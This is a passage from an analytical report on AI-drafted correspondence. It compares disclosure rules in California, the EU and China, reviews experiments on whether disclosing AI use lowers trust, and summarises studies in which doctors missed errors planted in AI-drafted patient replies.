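A message covered by the law must include a disclaimer that generative AI produced it and clear instructions for contacting a human. In a letter, email or similar message, the disclaimer must appear prominently at the beginning. In an online chat it must stay visible throughout, and in a phone call the patient must hear it at the start and the end.

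A message needs neither the disclaimer nor the contact instructions if it was "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider". Even without the instructions, patients can usually reply to a doctor's message.

The reviewer must hold a licence or certificate under the part of California's code that governs the healing arts, which covers nurses as well as doctors. The reviewer doesn't have to be the named sender, know the patient or practise in the relevant specialty. The EU guidelines on published text rely on relevant knowledge instead of a credential.

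The statute defines eight terms, including "clinic" and "physician's office", but not "read" or "reviewed". The use of both words suggests that reviewing involves more than reading, since the second word would otherwise add nothing. But the statute doesn't require the reviewer to open the patient's record, check the facts or keep any evidence of having done so. A doctor who approved a draft without opening it clearly wouldn't qualify for the exemption, but one who skimmed it in ten seconds and noticed nothing wrong might. The EU's wording on cursory approval would probably exclude such a quick skim.

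Duane Morris (2024), a law firm, notes that AB 3030 lists no specific penalties. Regulators enforce it with their existing powers. Health facilities and clinics answer to the state under their licensing rules, and physicians answer to the Medical Board of California or the Osteopathic Medical Board.

### How California's exemption replaced a fuller notice

Under an earlier draft of AB 3030, proposed in April 2024, a written message generated by AI and reviewed by a human provider would have carried a disclaimer stating both facts (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 3030 (Calderon)*, 2024). The committee wanted patients to be able to read such messages with suitable scepticism.

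Amendments on 27 June 2024 removed that combined disclaimer, exempted reviewed messages instead, and narrowed the bill to clinical information. The Medical Board of California supported the bill, but its *Legislative Analysis* (2024) contradicts itself by listing these changes near the top and still describing the combined disclaimer as a requirement in a later paragraph.

In August, Farouk and Soares (2024) told the state senate in *AB 3030 (Calderon)* that the California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association were neutral on the amended bill. They acknowledged that patients want to know whether messages "really came from those providers or were generated by AI". When a clinician has reviewed the draft, the amended bill does not require providers to tell patients that AI generated it.

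The exemption's defenders could reply that a message does come from the doctor once she has checked it and adopted it as her own. In Goffman's terms, she is then the principal, whoever composed the sentences. This is a good argument for treating reviewed and unreviewed messages differently, but a weaker one for not disclosing the AI drafting, because the April wording already made that distinction visible to the patient. The stronger objection to the April wording is that a patient might trust good advice less because of the disclaimer, and a clinician who has done the checking would get no benefit from it.

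### Other American approaches to review

California's exemption was still law in 2026, when the California Legislature's *SB 903 (Padilla)* analysis restated it. SB 903 is a psychotherapy bill that would allow some professional uses of AI with the client's consent, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). A therapist would have to mention the AI to get that consent, so under this approach a private review wouldn't replace notice.

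Another California bill, AB 1979, deals with clinicians' judgement when AI informs a patient's care. An earlier version would have required a licensed professional to exercise independent judgement when reviewing and approving clinical decisions based on AI output. After amendments in July 2026, health facilities and clinics would only have to take reasonable steps to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise that judgement. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences notes that the amendments also deleted a requirement to ensure that no clinical decision is based solely on AI output.

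That change matters because a doctor who is able to exercise judgement may not do so. Opponents had called the bill too rigid for tools already in wide use, and Epic, whose software drafts patient replies, was on record against it. Neither version of the bill would have defined "reviewed" for the purposes of AB 3030, but the change shows how quickly a duty to exercise judgement can become a duty to make it possible.

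In Texas, human review doesn't remove the duty to disclose. SB 1188, a 2025 law, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes only if they review the records it creates, and they must also tell their patients that they use it. Diagnostic purposes include treatment recommendations based on a patient's record, so the law could cover some AI-drafted replies about medicines.

### China's rule on unlabelled output

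China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, normally require companies that offer covered chat or writing services to add a visible notice at the beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle of the text they generate. The companies must also put information about the text's origin in the metadata of the files they produce.

A user can ask for output without the visible notice. The provider may supply it once the user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling and use. The provider must then keep logs, including information about the user, for at least six months.

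The user doesn't have to give a reason or review anything. The log can help an investigator trace unlabelled text to the account that requested it, which neither AB 3030 nor the EU's code guarantees. The log can't show whether the text was accurate or whether anybody read it before sending it, and the recipient never sees the log.

China's measures require users who publish AI-generated content through an online platform to declare it, with no exception for content they have reviewed. China is therefore stricter than the EU about reviewed public text, but more permissive about private messages that nobody has checked.

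### The rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Who must review | What review means | What record is kept | What the recipient learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | An AI system interacts directly with a person | The human who conducts the exchange and sends the reply | "Properly reviewed", undefined | None specified | Nothing after review; otherwise that it is AI and, for an agent, whom it acts for |
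| EU, Article 50(4) | A deployer publishes AI text to inform the public on a matter of public interest | People with relevant knowledge, or an editor with real authority; someone must also hold editorial responsibility | Examining the substance, including checking facts | Under the code, a policy and a named responsible person, but no record of each review | Nothing about AI after review, but can look up who is responsible; otherwise a label |
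| California, AB 3030 | A health provider uses generative AI for a message about a patient's health | Any licensed or certified health care provider | "Read and reviewed", undefined | None specified | Nothing after review; otherwise a disclaimer and how to contact a human |
| China, 2025 measures | A covered service generates text | Nobody | No review needed | The provider's log, for at least six months | Possibly nothing if the user asked for unlabelled text and sends it privately; a declaration if the user publishes it online |

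All four rules can leave a recipient unaware that AI was used, but they set different conditions. Only Article 50(4) comes with a detailed account of adequate review, and only China's measures require a record tied to a particular user's request. None requires a record showing that a particular person examined a particular message. Whether that encourages token review depends on how people behave under the rules, which can't be determined from their wording.

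Article 50(2) of the AI Act separately requires providers to mark AI output in a way that machines can detect. Human review doesn't lift that requirement, but a recipient can't see the mark by reading the message.

### Message A: the clinic's reply about a medicine

In California, AB 3030 covers message A because generative AI wrote it and it concerns a patient's health. The clinic had to include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human unless the doctor read and reviewed the draft, and the patient can't tell from the message whether the doctor did.

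The clinic's choice of reviewer could also change the result. A nurse who reads and reviews the draft satisfies the exemption even if the doctor whose name is on the message never sees it. A licensed person would then have reviewed the message, but the signature would suggest it was the doctor.

An EU clinic would not have to label a reply to one patient under Article 50(4), because the reply isn't published. Under Article 50(1), a draft that the doctor has properly reviewed and sent needs no notice either. It is less clear whether a draft sent unread needs one. On one reading it doesn't, because a person sent it and the patient never interacted directly with the AI. On the other it does, because the exclusion requires proper review as well as sending. The second reading fits better with the Commission's warning about circumvention, but a supplier could reasonably argue for the first until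 a court rules on it.

### Message B: the manager's condolences

No rule in the table gives the grieving employee a right to know that a chatbot drafted the manager's email. The manager sent it personally, so the employee didn't interact directly with the chatbot. The email also wasn't published, since it went to one person, and it had nothing to do with clinical care. In China, the chatbot's provider might have put a notice in the text, but the manager could have asked for a version without one.

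In the EU, the manager doesn't need the human-review exemption for published text, because Article 50(4) doesn't cover the email at all. Under that provision, pasting in the draft unread would be as lawful as reviewing it carefully. The reader of this email is the most likely of the four messages' readers to care who chose the words, even though the rules cover it least.

### Message C: the flood notice

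Under the EU test, a flood notice that anyone can read informs the public about safety, so the city must label it unless the exemption applies. The European Commission includes a close parallel in its examples of exempt text: AI-generated public safety warnings that an official approves before distribution and for which a public agency takes responsibility.

"Approves" in that example has to mean more than signing, because the guidelines exclude cursory approval. The press officer can check the notice against the engineer's notes but may not realize that the notes give the wrong river level or omit a closed bridge. The safest arrangement is for the engineer to check the facts in the final text and for the official to take editorial responsibility. Residents would then not be told about the chatbot, but they could find out which office is responsible for the notice.

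The city could still lose the exemption after the official approves the notice. Suppose the press officer then has the chatbot shorten it for social media. If the short version replaces "leave by the north road" with "leave now", a resident may drive towards the water. The city must have someone review the new version properly or publish it with a label.

In California, AB 3030 wouldn't apply, because a flood notice isn't about a patient's health. In China, a city office that posted the notice on an online platform would have to declare that AI was involved, even if the engineer had checked every word.

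### Message D: the agent's contract email

Nobody on the sender's side read message D, so no exemption based on human review can apply. If the message falls under the EU rules, the agent's provider must have designed the agent to disclose that it is AI and, in the Commission's view, who it is negotiating for. The recipient is acting for a company, but that doesn't change the duty, because a human is still reading the email.

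If a human negotiator took over, examined each draft and sent it personally, the agent would be a drafting tool, and the law wouldn't require anyone to tell the other side about it. Having a manager available to step in wouldn't be enough to remove the disclosure requirement. If the recipient's company also used an agent, and no person was meant to see the exchange, Article 50(1) wouldn't require either agent to identify itself.

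AB 3030 does not help the recipient outside health care, and under China's measures the sender could have asked for output without a visible label. Even the EU notice identifies only the machine and the party behind it, so the recipient of a contract offer would not learn from it whether anyone at that party has approved the price.

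## Predicting how recipients react to disclosure

The law lets senders decide whether to disclose AI use in most private messages. Most experiments find that people trust a sender less once they learn that AI was involved. How much less depends on the kind of message and how much of the writing the AI did. A sender who doesn't disclose AI use usually avoids this loss of trust, because readers rarely recognise AI text unaided, but risks a larger loss if somebody else reveals it.

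### The trust penalty and the legitimacy explanation

In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, on tasks ranging from communications to data analysis and art. Disclosing AI use lowered trust in all 13 experiments. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports how much trust fell in some cases. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

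Schilke and Reimann attribute the fall in trust to a loss of legitimacy, meaning the sense that somebody is behaving properly for their role. People still expect a human to do the thinking and writing in many jobs, and a disclosure draws attention to a departure from that. According to a passage that Glessmer (2025) quotes in a blog post on the paper, participants trusted a person who used AI even less than an AI system that did the same task alone. The simpler explanation, that people doubt the quality of AI output, doesn't easily explain that result, since the person was there to catch mistakes.

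Ober reports that trust still fell when the researchers tried gentler disclosures, which said either that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed the AI's output. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Trust fell even among participants who often used AI themselves.

*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, tested disclosure in correspondence rather than in grading or graphic design. Ninety-four people imagined working for a warehouse company and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed one of their coworkers. One group then saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the other saw only a spinning "loading" wheel. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second.

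That is an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.46, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who didn't know about ChatGPT would trust the director more about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Participants who knew about ChatGPT also rated the director as less committed to his job and less authentic, and his working practices as less typical. These ratings were associated with lower trust. The experiment varied only the disclosure, so it can't establish which of these impressions caused the others.

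The penalty isn't universal. When the researchers asked another 130 people about a human resources manager who used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates, 54 had no concerns about whether this was appropriate. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) also cites a 2024 experiment by Li and Yang in which an "AI-generated" label made no significant difference, whether AI or a human had written the text.

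### Managers' emails

Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman, two business school researchers, surveyed 1,100 professionals about a manager's congratulatory email, according to ScienceBlog. The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* explains that participants evaluated versions supposedly written with low, medium or high levels of AI assistance. When the manager had used little AI, 83% thought the manager sincere, but only 40% to 52% did when the manager had used a lot, CORDIS's *Should AI write your work emails?* reports. Participants objected to the sender, since they generally found the AI-assisted messages polished and professional.

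A work email about a less personal subject produced a different result. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (2026), Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins showed 547 people a message in favour of remote work from somebody called JT. Each participant saw it as either a work email or a social media post, with one account of how JT had produced it, and then rated JT's trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

| What participants learned about the text | Trust in JT, work email | Trust in JT, social media post |
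|---|---|---|
| JT wrote it without AI | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT wrote part of it and used AI to refine and present the ideas | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI wrote all of it, with no oversight by JT | 4.11 | 4.15 |

In the email, AI assistance lowered JT's score by 0.15 points, which was not statistically significant. Having AI write the whole email lowered it by 1.42 points, about a quarter of the original score. Participants were about as willing to use the assisted email as the unassisted one when forming their own opinion, but much less willing to use the fully automated one.

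This seems to conflict with Schilke and Reimann's finding that even proofreading lowers trust, but the email experiment had 100 people or fewer in each group and could have missed a small penalty. JT's email also states an opinion that JT evidently holds, whereas congratulations are worth little if the sender didn't mean them. A manager who uses AI to tidy up a policy email therefore probably risks less by disclosing it than one who uses it to praise somebody.

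### Replies to patients

The best evidence on patient messages comes from *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025). In late 2023, the researchers sent invented exchanges to members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system, and 1,455 people responded. The patient in each exchange wanted a refill, asked about a drug's side effect, or had a scan that might show cancer. Either a physician or GPT-3.5 had written the reply. The researchers varied the stated author independently of the actual one, so some participants read AI text labeled as human, some read human text labeled as AI, and some saw no label.

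Participants preferred the AI's replies, which tended to be longer and more detailed. On a five-point scale, they rated AI text 0.30 points higher for satisfaction and 0.43 points higher for making the patient feel cared for. An AI label reduced satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label and by 0.09 points compared with no label. With an AI label, 78% of participants were satisfied, compared with 81% when there was no label.

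The label therefore lowered ratings by less than the AI's text raised them. Cavalier and colleagues found no sign that the two effects interacted, so they can be added together. Patients would then rate a labelled AI draft about 0.2 points higher than a physician's unlabelled reply. On these results, a hospital that worries about satisfaction scores has little reason to hide its use of AI. The researchers also found no detectable difference in the label's effect between more and less serious patient questions, though they say their sample may have been too small to show one.

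Replies labeled as human-written and replies with no label received similar scores. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people may assume a human wrote the message unless told otherwise. If so, a clinic that omits the notice leaves many patients with a false belief about who wrote the reply.

Disclosing AI use may affect patients' opinion of the doctor more than their opinion of the reply. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated physicians who were described as using AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, or were described with no mention of AI. Physicians who used AI only for administration scored 3.66 for trustworthiness, against 3.88 for those with no mention of AI, and people were less willing to book an appointment with them. Ratings didn't differ significantly among the three uses, so a clinic can't assume patients will see a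 drafting tool as harmless office software.

The content of advice may matter more than a label saying who wrote it. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, participants found advice from a licensed nurse more credible than advice from AI, but whether the advice seemed intuitive affected credibility more. A patient may therefore doubt a surprising claim about a medicine no matter who wrote it.

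### Messages meant to comfort

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, studied sympathy in nine experiments with 6,282 people. In the first, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited a minute for a reply they believed came from either an AI or another participant. An AI wrote every reply. People who thought a human wrote the reply found it more empathic (effect size 0.34). Across the experiments, the difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care.

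Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, repeated the first experiment with 272 people and a newer AI system. The result held, with an effect size of 0.47.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) seems to contradict this. Its 556 participants rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones, including replies from trained crisis responders, even when they knew which were which. But they were comparing different texts and judging replies to somebody else's troubles. Rubin and colleagues kept the source of the text the same and changed only what the person in distress believed the source was. Better wording can apparently outweigh an AI label for an onlooker, but people take less comfort from the same words when they think no human wrote them.

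People also tend to choose a human when they want sympathy. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports this result, and Rubin and colleagues found the same preference for human contact. None of this research tested the usual case in correspondence, where a person sends sympathy that software helped to word.

### Labels that mention a human reviewer

The evidence so far is discouraging on whether people are reassured by a label that mentions both the AI and the human review, like the one California dropped from AB 3030. In principle such a label should reassure them, because it addresses the obvious worry that nobody checked the AI text.

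In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave 2,280 people identical answers to medical questions in two experiments. Participants believed the author was a physician, an AI, or both together. In the second experiment, the combined version described a chatbot whose answers a licensed doctor had "revised and supplemented".

The combined label did no better than the AI label. In the first experiment, participants rated advice labeled as a physician's as more reliable than advice labeled as AI's (effect size 0.28) or as a combination of the two (0.29). The results for empathy were almost the same. In the second experiment, people were also less willing to follow advice labeled as involving AI (effect sizes of at least 0.31). The combined label was the accurate one, since ChatGPT had drafted every answer and a physician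 had edited and checked it.

Other research has found similar results. Glessmer quotes a study of medical advice by Shekar and colleagues in which a "doctor assisted by AI" label did not significantly improve ratings. Schilke and Reimann's "a human reviewed it" wording did not help either.

More detailed disclosure doesn't obviously help. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles that had no AI label, a one-line label or a detailed label covering human oversight and accountability as well as AI use. According to a summary in *Unspectacular Feed*, readers said they preferred the detailed labels and checked sources more often after seeing them, but they trusted the news less and were less inclined to subscribe. This may be because a long label keeps readers thinking about AI for longer.

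Short labels have a different weakness, which is that readers fill in what the label leaves out. Sahebi and colleagues cite research by Altay and Gilardi on news headlines, in which people took "AI-generated" to mean that a machine had done everything without human oversight. A sender whose software only reworded a paragraph would be unwise to use that phrase.

Cavalier and colleagues asked participants to rank five possible notices for patient messages. The most popular, which 33% put first, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Its appeal is understandable, since it names the doctor first and never mentions AI. But if the software composed the reply and the doctor approved it, the notice reverses their roles. The ranking measured which wording people liked, and the researchers didn't test whether that wording preserved trust.

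None of these experiments tested a label that names the reviewer and what they checked, such as "Drafted with AI. Dr Osei checked the dose against your record." This could work better than an anonymous "reviewed by a doctor" because the patient would know who is answerable and for what. Reis and colleagues mention one earlier study in which people trusted a human working with AI significantly more after being assured that humans would make the final decision. That is encouraging, but a clinic that adopts a named label should test it on its own patients before assuming it removes the penalty.

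### Staying silent

A sender who doesn't disclose AI drafting often benefits from the AI's writing without being penalized for using it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had a total of 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion. An AI then produced another version for each writer to edit until it reflected their view. 11,091 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones the AI had helped write.

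In the main study, readers rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 9.5 points out of 100 higher for clarity and 23.4 points higher for informativeness. They also thought the writers were more confident and friendlier, and were much more likely to think they were well educated. But the writers also seemed more extreme in their opinions, and most writers said they didn't want that.

Human approval did little to prevent this. Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were minor. Warning them that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme didn't make them edit more often. In another experiment, the more the AI had distorted a writer's image, the more readers trusted the writer and the more persuasive they found the AI text. The recipient of an unlabelled message may therefore trust its sender partly because of qualities that the AI supplied.

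Readers can't reliably spot AI text. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa et al., 2025) reviews earlier research which found that people are increasingly unable to tell AI text from human writing, and that knowing about language models doesn't help much. The 2026 LinkedIn study similarly found that, by default, readers didn't trust unlabeled AI-altered posts any less, and the researchers advise readers not to judge authorship by style alone. More detailed prompts made the posts both better regarded and easier to detect, so the best-received messages aren't necessarily the least likely to be recognized as AI-written.

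Silence about AI use does harm when readers are suspicious. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes the "replicant effect", in which people penalise suspected AI text when they believe they are seeing a mix of human and AI writing. The effect comes from a 2019 experiment with Airbnb profiles. According to the LinkedIn study, humans had written all of the text, so participants distrusted people who had done their own writing. As AI drafting spreads, honest writers may lose some trust because others don't disclose their AI use.

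Suspicion seems to matter for sympathetic messages too. Rubin and colleagues found that participants who suspected AI had helped with a "human" reply rated it as less empathic. Zhao saw the same tendency, but it was not statistically significant in her smaller sample. Participants formed these suspicions themselves, so replies that felt cold could have led them to suspect AI, rather than the other way around.

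### Being exposed

In Schilke and Reimann's research, trust fell most when a third party revealed the AI use, for example after running an AI detector. Schilke calls this "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned" in Ober's report. The sender then has to explain both the use of AI and the silence about it. In University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), the two researchers conclude that being upfront may still be the better policy.

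Whether that advice serves a self-interested sender depends on the chance of being found out. Few recipients will detect AI drafting from the text alone, but a colleague may mention the chatbot, or a patient may ask for the audit log. A sender who doesn't expect to be found out has a selfish reason not to disclose, which matters for how review exemptions work in practice.

Nakano and colleagues studied something close to exposure, since their participants heard about the AI after forming an impression of the author. The 261 participants in Japan read several kinds of text, including a gratitude letter, an apology, a news article and an encyclopedia entry, and rated the author. The researchers then told them what percentage of the text supposedly came from AI, from 0% to 100%, highlighted those sentences, and had them rate the author again. GPT-4o had generated every text, so the differences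 between groups came from what participants were told about the AI.

Learning that AI had been used generally made participants see the author as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable. The effect was strongest for social and interpersonal writing, where participants complained of lost sincerity and effort. People who knew more about AI were more tolerant, and some appreciated its use. This is somewhat more hopeful than Schilke and Reimann's results for frequent users, perhaps because understanding a tool is different from using it often.

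### Wanting to know and disliking the answer

People say they want to be told when AI helped write a message, but they judge the sender less favorably when told. Sahebi and colleagues' participants rated the importance of disclosing AI help with writing in general at 5.40 out of 7 on average. In *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, patients similarly wanted human review and clear disclosure for summaries of clinical trials, but trusted documents most when humans had produced them without AI.

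Sahebi and colleagues call this the "disclosure paradox" and warn that it encourages people to hide their use of AI. Their participants didn't foresee the penalty. When asked how a disclosure of AI help would affect their view of a text, their average answer was close to neutral. That prediction was about right for a work email with some AI assistance but too favorable for the social media post.

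People may want to know about AI so that they can read more warily, which is consistent with their giving lower ratings when they are told. In the experiment by Reis and colleagues, the lower rating was arguably a mistake, because a physician had checked the answers and the text was identical under every label. A real patient can't see any of that. If some doctors check drafts properly and others send them unchecked, a patient who learns only that AI was involved has some reason to be wary of both, and careful doctors lose trust because of careless ones.

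Cavalier and colleagues favour telling patients. They argue that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, and that hiding it would worsen the existing power imbalance between patient and clinician. They also report the opposing view of the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby, who doubts that a bare notice means much to patients and thinks a full technical explanation might overwhelm them. The researchers consider asking each patient whether they want to be told ethically reasonable but hard to put into practice.

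The small effect in their own data strengthens the case for notice, because three fewer satisfied patients in every hundred is a modest loss compared with misleading the rest. The fall in willingness to follow advice that Reis and colleagues found is a more serious objection, since a patient who ignores sound advice about a medicine could come to harm.

### What the experiments leave open

Nearly all of these studies used invented senders. Schilke and Reimann point out that their work concerns first encounters with strangers. A patient who has seen the same doctor for ten years has other grounds for trust, which might reduce the penalty. The long relationship might also make the disclosure more hurtful, as it could be coming from a friend.

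Most participants also reacted to a single message, whereas a clinic might attach the same disclosure to every reply for years. People may stop noticing it, or learn from experience that the labelled replies are sound. Sahebi and colleagues cite Nkembuh's study of remote professional work, in which AI-mediated communication reduced trust at first, but openness about it later strengthened working relationships.

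The experiments also made sure that people saw the label. Even so, about a fifth of the participants in the two AI groups in Sahebi and colleagues' study couldn't correctly say who had written the text they had just read. Fewer people would presumably notice small print at the bottom of a real email, which would reduce both the penalty for disclosure and the value of the notice.

What people say on a rating scale may differ from what they do. Reis and colleagues measured one behaviour, whether participants clicked a button to save a link to the platform that had supposedly given the advice. About 19% saved it when they believed a physician had answered, 19% when they believed an AI had, and 23% when they believed both had. The differences were not significant. Saving a link is much easier than taking a pill, but the result is a reason not to read too much into small differences in ratings.

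Finally, norms are changing. Cavalier and colleagues collected their data in 2023, when AI-drafted replies were a novelty. Schilke and Reimann's explanation implies that the penalty should shrink as AI drafting becomes normal, because people would no longer find it odd enough to question the sender's commitment or sincerity. Zhao's 2025 replication shows no such decline for sympathetic replies. However, it compared a human with an AI, and people may accept a human who uses AI before they accept an AI on its own.

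### Predictions for messages A and B

For message A, the clinic's reply about a medicine, a short notice would probably lower the patient's satisfaction only slightly. The closest evidence suggests a drop of about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, which a fuller and clearer draft could more than make up for. The patient might also be somewhat less inclined to follow the advice, and adding "reviewed by a doctor" probably wouldn't prevent that. A notice that names the doctor and the check she made is worth trying. The clinic should also ask whether patients acted on the advice, since a satisfaction score doesn't measure that.

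If a clinic doesn't disclose that AI drafts its replies, most patients will assume the doctor wrote them. Patients who later find out from a news story or a receptionist are likely to trust the clinic less than if it had told them from the start.

Disclosure would do far more harm to Message B, the manager's condolence email. No experiment cited here used a condolence, but heavy AI use cut the share of people who thought a congratulatory email was sincere from 83% to about half, and a bereaved employee has more reason to care about sincerity. Nakano and colleagues' results for personal letters and the hostile reaction to Vanderbilt's email both suggest that trust would fall steeply. The employee probably wouldn't detect the chatbot unaided, so the manager might succeed in hiding it, but being found out would be worse than admitting it. Even if the manager used AI only to correct the spelling,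 Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that mentioning it could reduce trust somewhat.

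## Reviewing a draft so that errors are caught

In the experiments on labels, patients were little reassured to learn that a doctor had reviewed an AI's answer. Their doubts have some basis, because when researchers planted mistakes in AI drafts, doctors failed to correct most of them.

Nearly all the evidence on reviewing drafts comes from patient messaging, so message A, the clinic's reply about a medicine, is the natural example. Reviewing message A is useful only if it could lead the doctor to send a different reply. She first needs her own view of what the patient should hear, so that she has something to compare the draft with. She also has to check the facts, such as the dose and the patient's other medicines, against the record, and look for omissions, such as a question about pregnancy or a warning about when to seek urgent care. Finally, she needs both the time and the permission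 to discard the draft. The EU's standard for published text includes most of these requirements.

### Planted errors that doctors missed

The most direct test is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft reply they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists. One misspelled a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

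Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors missed each error, according to epocrates. On average, doctors missed two thirds of the four errors, and only one doctor corrected them all. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited each faulty draft and still left the error in. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

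The study had no control group of doctors writing from scratch, so nobody knows how many would have overlooked the blood clot without an AI draft. The results show that review caught few of the errors, but not that drafting made the replies worse. The sample was also small. The doctors may have been careless because no real patient was waiting for an answer, although knowing that researchers would look at their replies could also have made them more careful.

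Hu and colleagues describe a more encouraging experiment with retina specialists, in which answers that combined an expert with GPT-4 scored higher for quality than those from experts alone or AI alone. This suggests that doctors can give better answers with a draft than without one, at least when the draft is sound.

### How drafts change what doctors say

In *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) compared replies that doctors wrote themselves with AI drafts that doctors edited, a comparison missing from Biro and colleagues' study. In 2023, six radiation oncologists at a Boston hospital answered simulated messages from cancer patients in their own words, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they considered them fit to send.

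The hospital's parent organisation, Mass General Brigham, reports that 58% of the drafts were acceptable without editing and that 7% would have been unsafe unedited. The 7% figure comes from 156 ratings by the physicians, some of whom rated the same drafts. In 11 ratings they saw a risk of severe harm, and in one a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was rather than about a medical fact.

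These figures are out of date, because GPT-4 is several generations old. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated drafts without knowing which system had written them. Drafts from two newer set-ups averaged 4.27 and 4.39 out of 5 for quality, compared with 2.95 for those from Epic's records system. The researchers didn't establish whether the higher-rated drafts were also safer.

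The oncologists cut very little from GPT-4's drafts, which averaged 169 words before editing and 160 after. The replies they wrote unaided averaged 34 words. The edited replies covered much the same ground as the drafts and differed clearly from the unaided ones. Agreement between doctors also rose, from 0.10 to 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

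Chen and colleagues suspect that doctors were adopting the AI's assessment instead of using the AI to phrase their own, though they acknowledge that more consistent and more informative replies may be an improvement. Adopting the AI's assessment would be worrying because the drafts told patients to come in for an examination less often than the doctors did, and misjudged urgency was the main source of harm.

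*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) suggests the same. When clinicians had used drafts, its automated checker found relatively more missed escalations of care and more replies that didn't say what to do if symptoms got worse.

Doctors reviewing a draft have trouble noticing what it leaves out, because nothing on the screen is wrong. Omissions are also common in AI-written clinical text. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* tested software that writes up consultations and found that omissions made up about 76% of all errors.

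AI-drafted replies to patients tend to omit questions about symptoms. In the 2026 Dartmouth study, Seegmiller and colleagues estimate that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special adaptation did so in 2% of drafts. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% for clinicians. A typical draft therefore gives an answer when the doctor might have wanted to ask for more information first.

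This study drew on 146,000 conversations but used 144,000 of them for training. The hospital didn't let the researchers use their models on live messages, so they estimated editing instead of observing it. They had another model compare each draft with a clinician's reply and count what the clinician would have had to add or delete. By this measure, the best drafts would cut editing by 25% to 26%, and using a colleague's reply as the draft would cut it by 24%. Doctors evidently answer the same message in quite different ways, so heavy editing doesn't necessarily mean that a draft was bad.

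### Automation bias

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, defines automation bias as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them. The clearest measurement he cites is from a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

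An AI's omissions can also mislead people. When using AI, ten breast-screening readers detected a median of 39% of the cancers that the AI had failed to flag, compared with 71% when they read the same cases without it. Similarly, if the draft of message A never mentioned a dangerous interaction, the doctor would be less likely to think of it.

Training doesn't reliably prevent people from missing errors in AI output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. Those whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, while those with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%. The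 trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

The problem also occurs with human advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice impaired doctors about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. A doctor who signs a nurse's draft is presumably at risk too.

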